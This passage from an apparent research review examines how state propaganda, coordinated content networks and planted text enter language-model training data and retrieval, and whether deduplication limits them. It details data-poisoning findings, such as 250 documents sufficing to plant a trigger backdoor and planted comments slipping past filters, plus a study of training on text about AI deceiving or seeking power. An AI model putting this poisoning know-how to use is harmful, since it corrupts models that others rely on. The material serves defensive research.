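The search compared five-word sequences, but used cosine similarity instead of the Jaccard similarity J. With A and B again standing for the two texts' sets of sequences, and no sequence repeated within a text, the cosine similarity is

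|A ∩ B| / √(|A| × |B|).

A value of 0.2 or more counted as a match. An 800-word script and a 1,000-word web page reach 0.2 if they share a passage of about 180 words. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs. Among pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant saw signs of copying in 86% and the other in 95%. Most matching pages shared sections with a state article rather than reprinting it in full, and many combined several unrelated texts.

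In all, 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched. The rate was similar for pages that mentioned soccer or the weather. For pages that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, it ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%. These higher rates are probably a better guide to the effect on political answers, since a model learns about the Party's Central Committee mainly from text about Chinese politics.

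Much of the matching text had spread beyond official sites. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news domain, compared with 8% of all the Chinese documents. The 12% is probably an underestimate, because the researchers' list of official and news sites was incomplete. The ten domains with the most matches included a biotechnology company, a machinery manufacturer and a site for reading fiction, and together the ten supplied only about 21,000 documents. A developer who blocked every site on the researchers' list would still keep most of the matching documents.

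The paper also reports 41 times as many matches to state text as documents from the Chinese Wikipedia's own domain. This comparison is uneven because it counts state text wherever it appears but Wikipedia text only at its original address. When the researchers searched for Wikipedia's wording the same way, the ratio fell to about 12.

### Why the matches survived deduplication

All these matches were still in the corpus after fairly strict deduplication. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023, *CulturaX*) merged the mC4 corpus with four releases of OSCAR, filtered the text and ran MinHash on all the documents in each language. They used five-word sequences and a Jaccard similarity threshold of 0.8, then kept one document per URL. For Chinese, MinHash cut the collection from 258 million documents to 222 million, and the URL check removed almost 4 million more.

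MinHash rarely links pages that share only a passage, because their Jaccard similarity (J) is too low. A cosine similarity of 0.2 corresponds to a J of at most 0.11. Suppose 30 newspaper sites print an 800-word script in full, and 30 company sites each paste the same 200 words of it into an otherwise different 1,000-word page. Each company page matches the script, with a cosine similarity of 0.22, but any two company pages have a J of only 0.11. MinHash deduplication would reduce the 30 newspaper pages to one and keep all 30 company pages.

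Lowering the threshold to J = 0.7 would therefore remove few of the matches. Removing repeated 50-token passages would probably eliminate many more, but it would also cut official statements out of articles that quote them to criticize them. Waight and colleagues measured only the deduplicated corpus, so their figures can't show whether deduplication raised or lowered the share of state-coordinated text.

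### Phrases that commercial models complete

The second study tested what commercial models had memorized. The researchers chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and 1,000 typical of other pages in CulturaX, using lasso regression, which keeps only the most informative predictors. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and compared its continuation with the real one. A phrase counted as memorized if changing fewer than 40% of the characters would turn the model's continuation into the real one.

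The five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the other phrases. About half of the memorized state phrases still qualified under a stricter limit of 20%.

To check whether state phrases were simply easier to guess, the researchers counted the different continuations of each opening in a 5% sample of the Chinese documents. Of the general web openings, 44% had only one continuation, compared with 6% of the state openings. The state phrases were therefore harder to guess, which supports the view that the models had seen them in training.

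The researchers suggest that models memorize the state phrases more because the state's coordination of language makes them more frequent, but their own counts make this doubtful. In the same sample, the typical state opening occurred 89 times and the typical general opening 3,469 times. Many of the general phrases were copyright notices and website disclaimers. Commercial developers may remove such boilerplate more thoroughly than CulturaX's makers did, which would leave the state phrases relatively more common in the models' training data. Nobody outside the companies can check this.

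A harder test used three-sentence passages from 6,499 articles whose scripts had run in at least 30 newspapers on one day. Together, the five models produced 50 near-copies of the second half of a passage, from 37 different passages. Three models completed a report on China's interest rate cut of May 2015 with the correct new rates, 5.1% for loans and 2.25% for deposits. Other near-copies were weaker evidence that a model had memorized a particular article, such as those of Xi's messages of condolence, whose wording hardly varies between disasters.

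### Further training of Llama 2

The third study tested whether such text changes a model's answers. The researchers took Llama 2 13B, a Meta model whose training data included very little Chinese, and trained copies of it further on one of three collections:

- 41,517 scripted newspaper articles;
- the same number of unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length;
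- pages from CulturaX with little or no wording in common with state-coordinated media, matched by length.

The researchers saved a version of each model after every 6,400 examples, up to 64,000, and gave each version the same short training in following English instructions. GPT-4o then compared each version's answers to 144 questions about China, asked in Chinese, with those of a model that had not been trained on the Chinese text.

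After training on 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model gave the answer more favorable to China's government almost 80% of the time. Training on unscripted news or CulturaX pages also made answers more favorable, but less so. When the researchers asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on CulturaX pages said it was. The model trained on scripted news called China a democracy, and the one trained on unscripted news described a hybrid system.

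The effect was strongest in Chinese. It also appeared in Japanese and, more weakly, in Korean, both of which share some tokens with Chinese, and to some extent in English. Repeating the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results. The change came from training, whereas in other cases a chatbot retrieves Russian propaganda while answering.

This is the paper's best evidence that state text can cause a slant, but it doesn't test deduplication, because the researchers increased the number of training examples, not the number of copies of a particular article. The 6,499 widely printed articles in the scripted collection belonged to only 1,788 clusters of near-copies. Keeping one article from each cluster would remove 4,711 articles, or 11% of the collection. The paper gives no such count for the other two collections, so repetition may explain part of the difference between the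 collections. A direct test would train one model on the scripted articles as they are and another on the same number of tokens after removing the near-copies.

The experiment may also overstate how strongly the articles would affect a model in ordinary pretraining. The Chinese text came at the end of training, when text tends to have a stronger effect, and it made up nearly all the Chinese in the model's training data. A commercial model would be trained on the same articles along with billions of other pages.

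### The same questions in two languages

If state media influences a model mainly through Chinese text, the model should give more favorable answers about China in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, researchers tested this by asking commercial models the same questions in both languages. They translated the answers so that judges could not tell which language each had come from.

Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers and, for questions about China, chose the one originally written in Chinese as more favorable 75.3% of the time. For questions about other countries, they did so 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance. The researchers then used language models to judge answers to a larger set of questions. The Chinese answer about China was more favorable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Each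 company's larger model showed the bigger gap. Adjusting the results with a sample of human judgments changed them little.

The fifth study repeated the comparison with questions from real users that mentioned Xi or the Communist Party. It used 822 from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. Every model again gave more favorable answers in Chinese. The researchers estimate that only 1.7% of the Chinese conversations in WildChat began with a prompt about Chinese politics. Almost half of the prompts in their sample asked for a piece of writing, such as a school essay, rather than an answer.

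The sixth study compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. The researchers asked four models 4,941 questions about these countries, in the national language and in English. For countries with less press freedom, answers in the national language were more favorable to the government and its institutions than answers in English. For the freest countries, answers in the national language were about as favorable as those in English or slightly less so.

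According to Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs*, the companies had essentially retired these models by the time the paper appeared, so the researchers repeated the memorization test, the two-language comparison and the country comparison on newer ones. After two years of development, every newer model still gave more favorable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese, and the newer models completed far more of the state phrases. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favorable answers in the national language was −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

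### Other possible causes

The country comparison is evidence against national pride as the main explanation. People may write more warmly about their own country even without government direction, but Swedish and Danish writers should then produce the same effect. The models' Chinese answers were also more favorable to Russia and North Korea, but not clearly more or less favorable to Britain or the United States. The political line of Chinese media might explain this pattern, but national pride would not.

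Models may also be blander or more positive in languages with little training data, including those of some countries with the least press freedom, such as Turkmenistan and Tajikistan. As a check, the researchers asked the models about the United States and China in each of the 37 languages. They generally did not find the same relationship with press freedom, although answers in the languages of less free countries were somewhat more favorable to China.

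Companies' later training is harder to rule out. A developer may train a model to be balanced or critical mainly in English, which would leave a gap between languages even if state text had no special influence. The Llama experiment avoids this problem because all its models had the same later training, but it can't show how much of the gap in commercial models comes from later training. A model might also use the language of a prompt to predict what its reader wants to hear. None of the six studies separates that effect from a slant learned from state media.

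Developers can also shape political answers directly. When GPT-4o compared its own answers with those of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, it rated DeepSeek's as more favorable to China for 99% of the questions, in both Chinese and English. Both models answered in the same language each time, so differences between text in the two languages can't be the whole explanation.

Media control also includes censorship, and governments that distribute their own message usually suppress criticism too. The country comparison therefore measures the combined effect of more official text and less opposing text. Deduplication can reduce only the effect of the additional official text.

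### Adding text about AI behavior

Researchers can control the balance of opinion more precisely if they train models from scratch. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this with text about AI systems in *Alignment Pretraining*, to test whether training a model on text about AI deceiving people or seeking power makes it more likely to choose such actions itself. They call such behavior misaligned, and behavior that respects human intentions aligned.

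Researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each on 500 billion tokens from the DataComp-LM corpus, then on 50 billion tokens of longer and higher-quality text. They left this text unchanged for the first model and filtered out most discussion of AI for the second. For the other two, they kept the ordinary text and added documents that made up about 1% of the total. These documents showed AI systems behaving well for the third model and behaving badly for the fourth.

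Language models wrote the added documents, which included news articles, textbook chapters, research papers and science fiction. The documents were based on 2,671 test scenarios, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per scenario. The researchers generated no documents for another 1,503 scenarios, to see whether any effect carried over. Each test question offered one aligned and one misaligned action. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned one before any later training.

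| Training text | Scenarios used for the documents | Held-back scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The fall to 6% on the held-back scenarios suggests that the model had learned a general expectation about how AI systems behave, not just the answers to particular questions. The evidence that negative text does harm is weaker, because adding documents about misaligned AI raised the rate by six points on the first set and had no effect on the second. Random choice would give 50%, so 45% and 51% may also reflect weak preferences more than a settled tendency.

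Tice and colleagues call the additions upsampling, but most of the added documents probably appeared only about once. The added text for each model came to about 5.5 billion tokens, roughly the total length of the documents written for it. The experiment shows the effect of many different texts expressing the same attitude, and ordinary deduplication would leave most of those texts in place. It didn't test whether 2,800 copies of one document per scenario would have worked as well.

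Much of the effect survived later training. Tice and colleagues trained all four models on 2.15 million conversations and then on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with aligned examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on unchanged text. But the model trained with misaligned examples also chose the misaligned action less often than the model trained on unchanged text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may have made that behavior easier for later training to correct.

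When the researchers added the aligned documents throughout training, the model finished with a misalignment rate of 13.2%. The rate was 15.2% when they added the documents only during the last 1% of training before the conversations, using about a tenth as much added text. This resembles the Llama experiment, where a fairly small amount of text at the end of training had a large effect.

The results come from one training run per condition and from multiple-choice questions, which are very different from the decisions an AI agent makes with real tools. Tice and colleagues also did not use reinforcement learning, which leading developers now use widely. They leave open whether the effects would persist in larger models with much more later training.

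The Llama experiment offers less evidence about whether the effect lasts. The effect survived training on 6,706 English instructions but weakened after training on Chinese translations of them. Later training in the language of the slanted text may therefore counteract a slant better than training in English.

### Volume, phrasing and missing criticism

Both training experiments suggest that models can adopt an attitude that many documents express, but the volume of text alone doesn't determine how far. In the Llama experiment, equal numbers of examples had different effects depending on their source. In the work on AI behavior, equal amounts of positive and negative text affected the models to very different degrees, and a tenth of the positive text had almost the full effect when it came late in training.

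Waight and colleagues expect institutions to have the most influence when they produce a large amount of text, phrase key ideas consistently and publish in a language that few people elsewhere use. Consistent phrasing probably helps a model reproduce official slogans, consistent with evidence that memorization depends on shared wording. Tice and colleagues produced a large change in attitude with documents in many forms, so consistent phrasing isn't necessary for such a change. The Llama experiment can't isolate the effect of phrasing, because scripted and unscripted Chinese news may also differ in how strongly they praise the government.

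Text can also shift a model's views when the training data contains opposing text. The model trained with aligned examples also trained on all the ordinary discussion of AI, including negative discussion, yet it chose misaligned actions far less often than the filtered model. Adding the same examples to filtered text gave a similar result. Llama 2 had trained on a large amount of English text before the Chinese articles, and its original answers could be critical of China's government. Missing criticism may matter more in a language such as Turkmen, in which a government controls much of what people publish and few outsiders write, but none of these experiments removed criticism while holding the amount of official text constant.

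Removing reprints is more likely to stop a model from reciting a government's text than from adopting its attitude. A government that issues a new script every week creates many distinct articles, and a search for duplicate pages misses passages from them that appear on unrelated sites. To limit the slant, a developer would have to measure the balance of sources on a subject after deduplication, separately for each language.

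## Case reports of networks built to multiply content

Some operators create copies on purpose by publishing the same material on many sites they control. Most of the well-documented cases are Russian. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether such networks change what AI systems tell people. Nearly all have tested chatbots that can search the web, so most of their results mix the effects of training and retrieval.

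### The Pravda network

In February 2024 the French agency Viginum, which monitors foreign interference online, exposed a group of sites it called Portal Kombat. Most later reports call it the Pravda network, after the Russian word for truth. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026), in *TildeOpen LLM*, put its size at over 190 sites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) gave about 150 sites in dozens of languages, and the Australian university UTS (2025) gave about 182 domains across 74 countries. Some of the sites are subdomains of one main address, so the totals may depend on whether each subdomain is counted as a separate site.

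The sites mostly republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels, often in translation. They published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day. Near-duplicate detection should catch many same-language copies, but not the translations. In a deduplicated corpus, the network may therefore add most to languages in which few other people write about the same subjects.

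The claim that the network targets AI systems rests mainly on inference. In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit that studies disinformation, concluded that manipulating AI was probably a more important goal than reaching human readers, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). This practice became known as large language model (LLM) grooming.

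Maxwell (2025), in *Russia Is 'Grooming' Global AI Models to Cite Propaganda Sources*, also cites John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow and told Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI". But Dougan had his own network, which consisted of 167 sites with AI-generated content and names such as "Boston Times" and "Flagstaff Post", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. His speech is evidence of his own aims, not of why anyone built the Pravda network.

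### The Social Design Agency's plans

Leaked documents give more direct evidence of intent. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes 73 files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company under American, British and EU sanctions for supporting Kremlin-directed disinformation. The two Bloomberg journalists used historical internet records to confirm that 42 websites shown in the agency's screenshots existed.

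According to a January 2026 plan for Germany, 200,000 web pages had already been created. The plan's monthly targets included editing 100 articles for search engines and using edited articles to "train" six AI platforms. The planners apparently used "train" loosely, since an outside agency can't retrain a company's model. They may have meant publishing pages for chatbots to find, or pasting articles into conversations with them.

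Another proposal described a clone of Wikipedia for Armenia, with invented crimes by a leading politician and pro-Russian passages in the most-read articles. Baker and Bengani found three Wikipedia-style sites about Armenia, registered in January 2026. On one, an article about the Armenian diaspora was apparently copied from the Russian Wikipedia but lacked the original's references to the dissolution of the Soviet Union. Their hosting provider suspended the sites on June 9, two days after Armenia's election. If a crawler had saved an altered article before then, deduplication could keep the altered copy and delete the Wikipedia original.

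The agency also planned fake think tanks. One site, the "World Center for Strategic Studies", rewrites articles from established journals. It summarized a paper presented at a French institute and added its own conclusion that Europe faced a political and economic crisis.

These files show what the agency intended and some of what it built, but a contractor's own plans and performance figures are poor evidence that it succeeded. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues note in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence, partly to justify their budgets.

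### NewsGuard's audit and the data-void explanation

The debate about chatbots began with an audit published in March 2025 by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. According to The Daily Declaration (2025), NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the Pravda network. Maxwell reports that the chatbots repeated the claims in 33.55% of answers, debunked them in 48.22% and gave no real answer in 18.22%. Six of the ten stated as fact that President Zelensky had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, which had never been available in Ukraine.

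The online magazine Riddle reports that 56 of the 450 answers contained links to Pravda sites. Since 33.55% of the answers, or 151, repeated a claim, at least 95 of those had no such link. The chatbots may have found the claim on another site, learned it in training or accepted a false premise in the question. The audit couldn't separate these causes. Meduza's headline referred to training data, but the NewsGuard text it quotes described an attack on the data that chatbots retrieve.

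Alyukov and colleagues criticized NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions or its rules for classifying answers. They also objected that some questions were obscure and designed to evade safety filters, and that NewsGuard had confused repeating a claim with flagging it as disinformation. In April 2025 they ran their own test on ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. Five of their 13 questions came from NewsGuard's report, three were about widely debunked claims, and five were about details that appeared only in Pravda stories. They asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern.

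Only 21 of the 416 answers supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers cited Pravda sites, and just four of those used the citation to support the claim. Of the 34, 14 were responses to NewsGuard's questions, 20 were responses to questions about details found only on Pravda sites, and none were responses to questions about widely debunked claims.

The researchers attribute this pattern to data voids, which are subjects with little reliable information. If someone asks about a secret laboratory that only Pravda sites have described, a search engine may have nothing else to return. They argue that if flooding the web had changed the models more generally, Pravda citations would also have appeared in answers about well-covered subjects.

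That is a reasonable argument about retrieval, but citations can't show what a model absorbed in training. Both explanations can be true, because an operator can create a data void by inventing a story and then fill it with copies. Alyukov and colleagues accept that campaigns could do this but point out that Pravda republishes pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. Their effective sample is also smaller than 416, because asking a question 32 times reduces random variation but doesn't test more claims.

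### Later audits

Researchers in later studies chose their questions in very different ways. In *GEO for Geopolitics*, a 2026 report for the think tank Demos, Miller, Perry and Devine based their questions on claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights organization founded by the late Wagner leader Yevgeny Prigozhin (Euronews, *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, 2026). One Mistral model confirmed an invented story about Ukrainian officials mining cryptocurrency at state power stations and cited the foundation as its source (InternetUA, *Дослідження*, 2026). Overall, 31% of answers used the foundation's claims without mentioning their origin, and 52% rebutted them. *Haversack of RAG*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, objects that the questions were leading and that the study didn't prove anyone had designed the sites to influence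 AI.

The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large specifically on data voids, which are subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Over eight attempts, Mistral's answers ranged from a plain yes to a statement that there was no evidence. Each model gave 128 answers, which cover only 16 questions if every question was asked eight times.

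In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) used software to generate a broader sample of 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from ordinary news about Ukraine, and to put them to five models. More than half of the answers that presented the Kremlin's perspective also cast doubt on it.

Two other studies counted sources instead of false claims. In October 2025 the think tank ISD compared neutral questions with ones designed to elicit pro-Russian views. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) asked four AI assistants in three languages about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election.

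| Study | Sample | Subjects | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 450 answers, ten chatbots | 15 false claims from the Pravda network | 33.55% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 416 answers, four chatbots | 13 questions about Kremlin claims | 5% supported the claim; 8% cited Pravda |
| ISD | 300 questions, five languages | Neutral and slanted questions | 18% of answers included Russian state-attributed content |
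| Miller and colleagues | 3,000 answers, five models | 50 claims from ten articles | About one in six answers supported or amplified the claim |
| GDI | 128 answers from each of two models | Contested or false claims in data voids | 70% (Claude) and 71% (Mistral) repeated the claim |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | 18,263 answers, four assistants | Latvian election | 34.6% in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian cited hostile-state sources |
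| Greene and Shapiro | Nearly 90,000 answers, five models | Propaganda and news about Ukraine | Under 10% matched a Kremlin narrative, even on propaganda themes |

Some of the variation comes from definitions. GDI counted an answer as repeating a claim even if it named the Russian source and added a warning. Counting only answers that presented the claim as true would lower the rates to about 20% for Claude and 34% for Mistral. The wording of the questions also matters. ISD found Russian state-attributed sources in almost a quarter of answers to the slanted questions, but in just over 10% of answers to neutral ones.

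The choice of topics probably explains much of the remaining difference in rates. Rates were highest for claims that almost no sites except Kremlin-aligned ones had written about, and much lower in Greene and Shapiro's broad sample, as the data-void explanation predicts. Ordinary users' experience is probably closer to the broad sample.

The Latvian results fit the data-void explanation less well. The assistants cited hostile-state sources most often on well-documented subjects, and the language of the question made a large difference. A comparison with Sweden's 2026 election found a similar problem in Russian, where 20.9% of answers cited such sources. Most of these sources were openly Russian state media and institutions, and Pravda accounted for only 1% of the hostile-state citations in the Latvian study. The answers were generally factual, so data voids may still explain when chatbots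 repeat falsehoods, while language has more effect on which sources they cite.

In June and August 2026, Reporters Without Borders asked chatbots directly for material from RT and Sputnik, which the EU has sanctioned. According to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026), those three chatbots supplied summaries, links and verbatim excerpts. Gemini and Mistral's Vibe did so after repeated requests, and Meta AI refused. The researchers were testing whether users can get around the sanctions through a chatbot, so the results don't measure how often propaganda appears in answers to ordinary questions.

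### Search results after deduplication

Deduplicating a training corpus doesn't affect live search results, because those come from a search engine's index. Even if a developer deleted every Pravda page before training, a chatbot with web search could still find one published that morning.

The Volnoye claim appeared in Russian state media on July 19, 2026, and Mistral repeated it with an August date, so the model almost certainly found it by searching. In *AI Manipulation*, Miller calls planting such material "RAG poisoning", after retrieval-augmented generation, and distinguishes it from attacks on training data.

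In a data void, an operator may not need copies. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page about the best technology reporters at eating hot dogs and invented everything on it. Leading chatbots repeated the ranking less than 24 hours later. A day is far too short for companies to have trained new models on the page, although the title of Schneier's post refers to training data.

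DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) suggests blocking known propaganda domains when a chatbot searches. GDI tried this on Claude with a list of 191 sites. Blocking them reduced the number of answers with those sites in their search results from 30 of 34 to one. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim being tested hardly changed (10 without the list and 13 with it). The sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit. One likely reason is that unlisted sites carried the same claims, though the premise of the question may also have influenced the answers.

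### Evidence from trained models

Leaked plans can show a network's intent, page counts can show its scale, and chatbot answers provide examples. None of these case reports measured a network's effect on a trained model, which would require training the model with and without the network's pages. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, came closest by testing a model that could not search.

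It first looked for Pravda pages in Common Crawl. The archive held 37 articles from the English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site publishes a list of its pages for crawlers, which makes them easy to collect. Even if a single snapshot of 2.2 billion pages contained all 40,000, they would make up one page in 55,000. The English state-media collection that Li and colleagues extracted from FineWeb was about 2,000 times as large before they removed repeat captures. That collection covers outlets from many countries and includes only pages on the outlets' own domains, so reprints elsewhere would add to the total.

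DFRLab then gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model without chatbot training, the opening sentences of several articles. The model reproduced almost word for word a January 2023 RT article about alleged American biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times that year. It didn't reproduce text from Reliable Russian News, a site run by another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. The difference may be due to the number of copies per article, or to Meta's filtering and deduplication.

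Glassbridge is a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media under other names. Many of its sites load their text with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run, so the archived pages that DFRLab checked contained no article text.

The RT result is strong evidence that Meta trained on some copy of the article, but not that the model would present the article's claim as true when someone asks. DFRLab also couldn't test the Pravda network properly, because most of its articles appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023. DFRLab's warning that Pravda pages will almost certainly skew future models is therefore a prediction. It supports this prediction with a poisoning experiment in which researchers planted the texts themselves.

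Some developers have removed the network's pages anyway. Bergmanis and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages and, separately from deduplication, excluded domains under EU restrictions, including Pravda's. They still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text, so they sorted that text into 200 topic clusters and removed those on geopolitics, history, war and LGBT subjects, about 5% of the Russian documents. Blocking known domains evidently wasn't enough, and Chinese state-coordinated text in CulturaX also appeared mostly outside known government and news sites. Bergmanis and colleagues didn't test whether their filtering changed the model's answers.

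### Commercial networks

Companies use similar methods to promote products. Miller counts more than 50 firms in generative engine optimization, the business of getting a client's material into AI answers. *The AI at Google is being manipulated* (2026), a blog post by beeweststudio, reproduces a BBC investigation that found manipulated answers about health and personal finance from ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews. These cases mainly concern retrieval.

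Content farms that rewrite news are more likely to affect training than those that copy it verbatim, because rewriting helps their text survive deduplication. Counts of such sites, like Manach's for French, show the scale of the practice but not how many rewrites reached a training corpus or changed a model's answers.

Glassbridge domains also carry paid press releases, which load without JavaScript and so appear in Common Crawl as readable text. There is some evidence that Llama 3.1 memorized such releases. It reproduced one from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN almost word for word and, given only a company's name, produced the correct phone number and web address from another. DFRLab didn't count how many sites had carried these releases, so the results don't show how many copies the model needed to memorize them.

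## Security tests: planted, blocked and deleted texts

The case reports could not show how many planted documents it takes to change a trained model. Researchers can measure this by planting documents in training data themselves, which they call data poisoning. Deduplication seems like a natural defense, because it removes the repetition created when someone plants one text many times. It might also help someone remove a text from a corpus by finding copies they don't know about.

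### A fixed number of planted documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a study by researchers mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each model's training data. The documents were meant to plant a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a certain phrase, called the trigger. Here the behavior was producing gibberish.

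The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The researchers measured success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output. An increase of 50 meant noticeably broken text, and the successful backdoors caused increases of more than 200. The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but needed no more poisoned documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens.

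Earlier experiments had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the corpus, such as 0.1%. For the largest model here, which trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of the length the researchers used, and the number would grow with the corpus. A network like Pravda publishes that many articles in about two weeks. One person would struggle to write that many but could easily write 250. If copies count, an attacker may need to write only a few pages, because mirrors, syndication and repeat visits by a crawler can turn them into hundreds of captures.

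These experiments did not test deduplication. The researchers put the poisoned documents straight into the training data and left data filtering to future work. The documents had little in common apart from the trigger, so the result doesn't show that 250 copies of one document would work as well. If 250 copies did work, removing duplicates across the whole corpus would be a strong defense, since it would leave one copy, far fewer than the 100 documents that failed. Removing duplicates only within each snapshot would protect less, because a copy could remain in every snapshot.

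The planted behavior was also simple. In a second set of experiments, a model with 6.9 billion parameters learned to switch from English to German after a trigger, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor, and the team reports that its pretraining backdoors did not survive later training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that varied documents could plant a harmful behavior that survived later training on clean data. Because a filter would have to catch nearly every planted document, they recommend checking where training text comes from and monitoring what a deployed system does.

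### Planted text in real data pipelines

An attacker on the open web first has to get a text through crawling and filtering. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how likely comments posted under articles on other people's sites are to get through. They replaced existing comments in saved Common Crawl pages with planted text and ran the pages through the filters used for Olmo 3, without posting anything on real sites.

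About 3.4% of the sampled pages had comments. The planted text survived text extraction on 71.9% of those pages, and 5.5% of the extracted pages passed the filters for format, language and quality. The chance that a planted comment reaches the corpus from a randomly chosen page is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or 0.13%. That is small, but Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in the Olmo 3 corpus. At this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, which the researchers consider feasible with automated posting. The estimate applies to one pipeline, and it may be too high if sites block automated comments in ways that a saved page doesn't show.

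Document-level deduplication had no effect on whether the planted texts survived. They averaged about 38 words, which is too little shared wording for MinHash to match two otherwise different articles.

Graf and colleagues also measured how planted text favoring one company over a competitor affected models. When this text made up 0.1% of the training tokens, a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the favored company in 71.5% of test pairs, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Ordinary training on instructions then reduced the gap from 19 percentage points to less than three, but later training did not remove the behavior that Hu and colleagues planted. The two studies differ in model size, planted behavior and later training, so it is unclear which of these explains the different results.

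Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text before training on it. In a test by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed planted nonsense but kept about two-thirds of the planted claims, probably because a good rewrite preserves a text's meaning.

Opponents of AI companies already run tools that plant text, either by generating articles and code with deliberate errors or by trapping crawlers in an endless series of generated pages. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 704 captures from three sites running such tools in Common Crawl's snapshots for January to June 2026. One site reused a small pool of pages at many addresses, so removing duplicates cut its 179 captures to 55 documents. The other two generated new text for almost every capture, so deduplication removed only 16 of their 525. The researchers also looked for 36 earlier captures in the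 released FineWeb corpus and found one.

Quality filters did not reliably catch the errors either. In a sample of code from one tool, 66.5% of documents had mistakes such as broken logic. Yet 93.6% of the tool's code passed a public set of filters for training code, close to the 95.0% pass rate for ordinary GitHub code. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such filters check a document's form, not whether its content is correct. They did not train a model on this output, so its effect on models is unknown.

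A developer can also look for backdoors in the finished model. *ToxScreen* (2026) examines this for auditors who know what kind of harmful behavior to look for but have no access to the training data. Some of its poisoned models gave unusual results on tests of truthfulness, and some became easier to jailbreak in general. Such side effects could alert an auditor, but a backdoor may have none. Souly and colleagues found that poisoning barely changed a model's scores on standard benchmarks.

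### Copyright traps

Authors and publishers can legitimately plant text as a copyright trap, a unique sequence that they repeat in a work before publishing it. If a model later gives that sequence an unusually high probability, the owner has evidence that the developer trained on the work. The original proposal used up to 1,000 identical copies, so a developer who deletes repeated passages will unknowingly remove most of the trap.

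In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) tested whether traps would still work if their copies varied slightly. They created 100 traps of 100 tokens each and inserted each one ten times into a public-domain book. They then trained an existing 1.3-billion-parameter model on the books in a single pass and used a membership test to compare these traps with 100 the model had never seen.

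| Trap | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ten identical copies | 0.90 |
| One original and nine versions with 4 tokens changed | 0.87 |
| One original and nine versions with 32 tokens changed | 0.68 |
| One copy | 0.59 |

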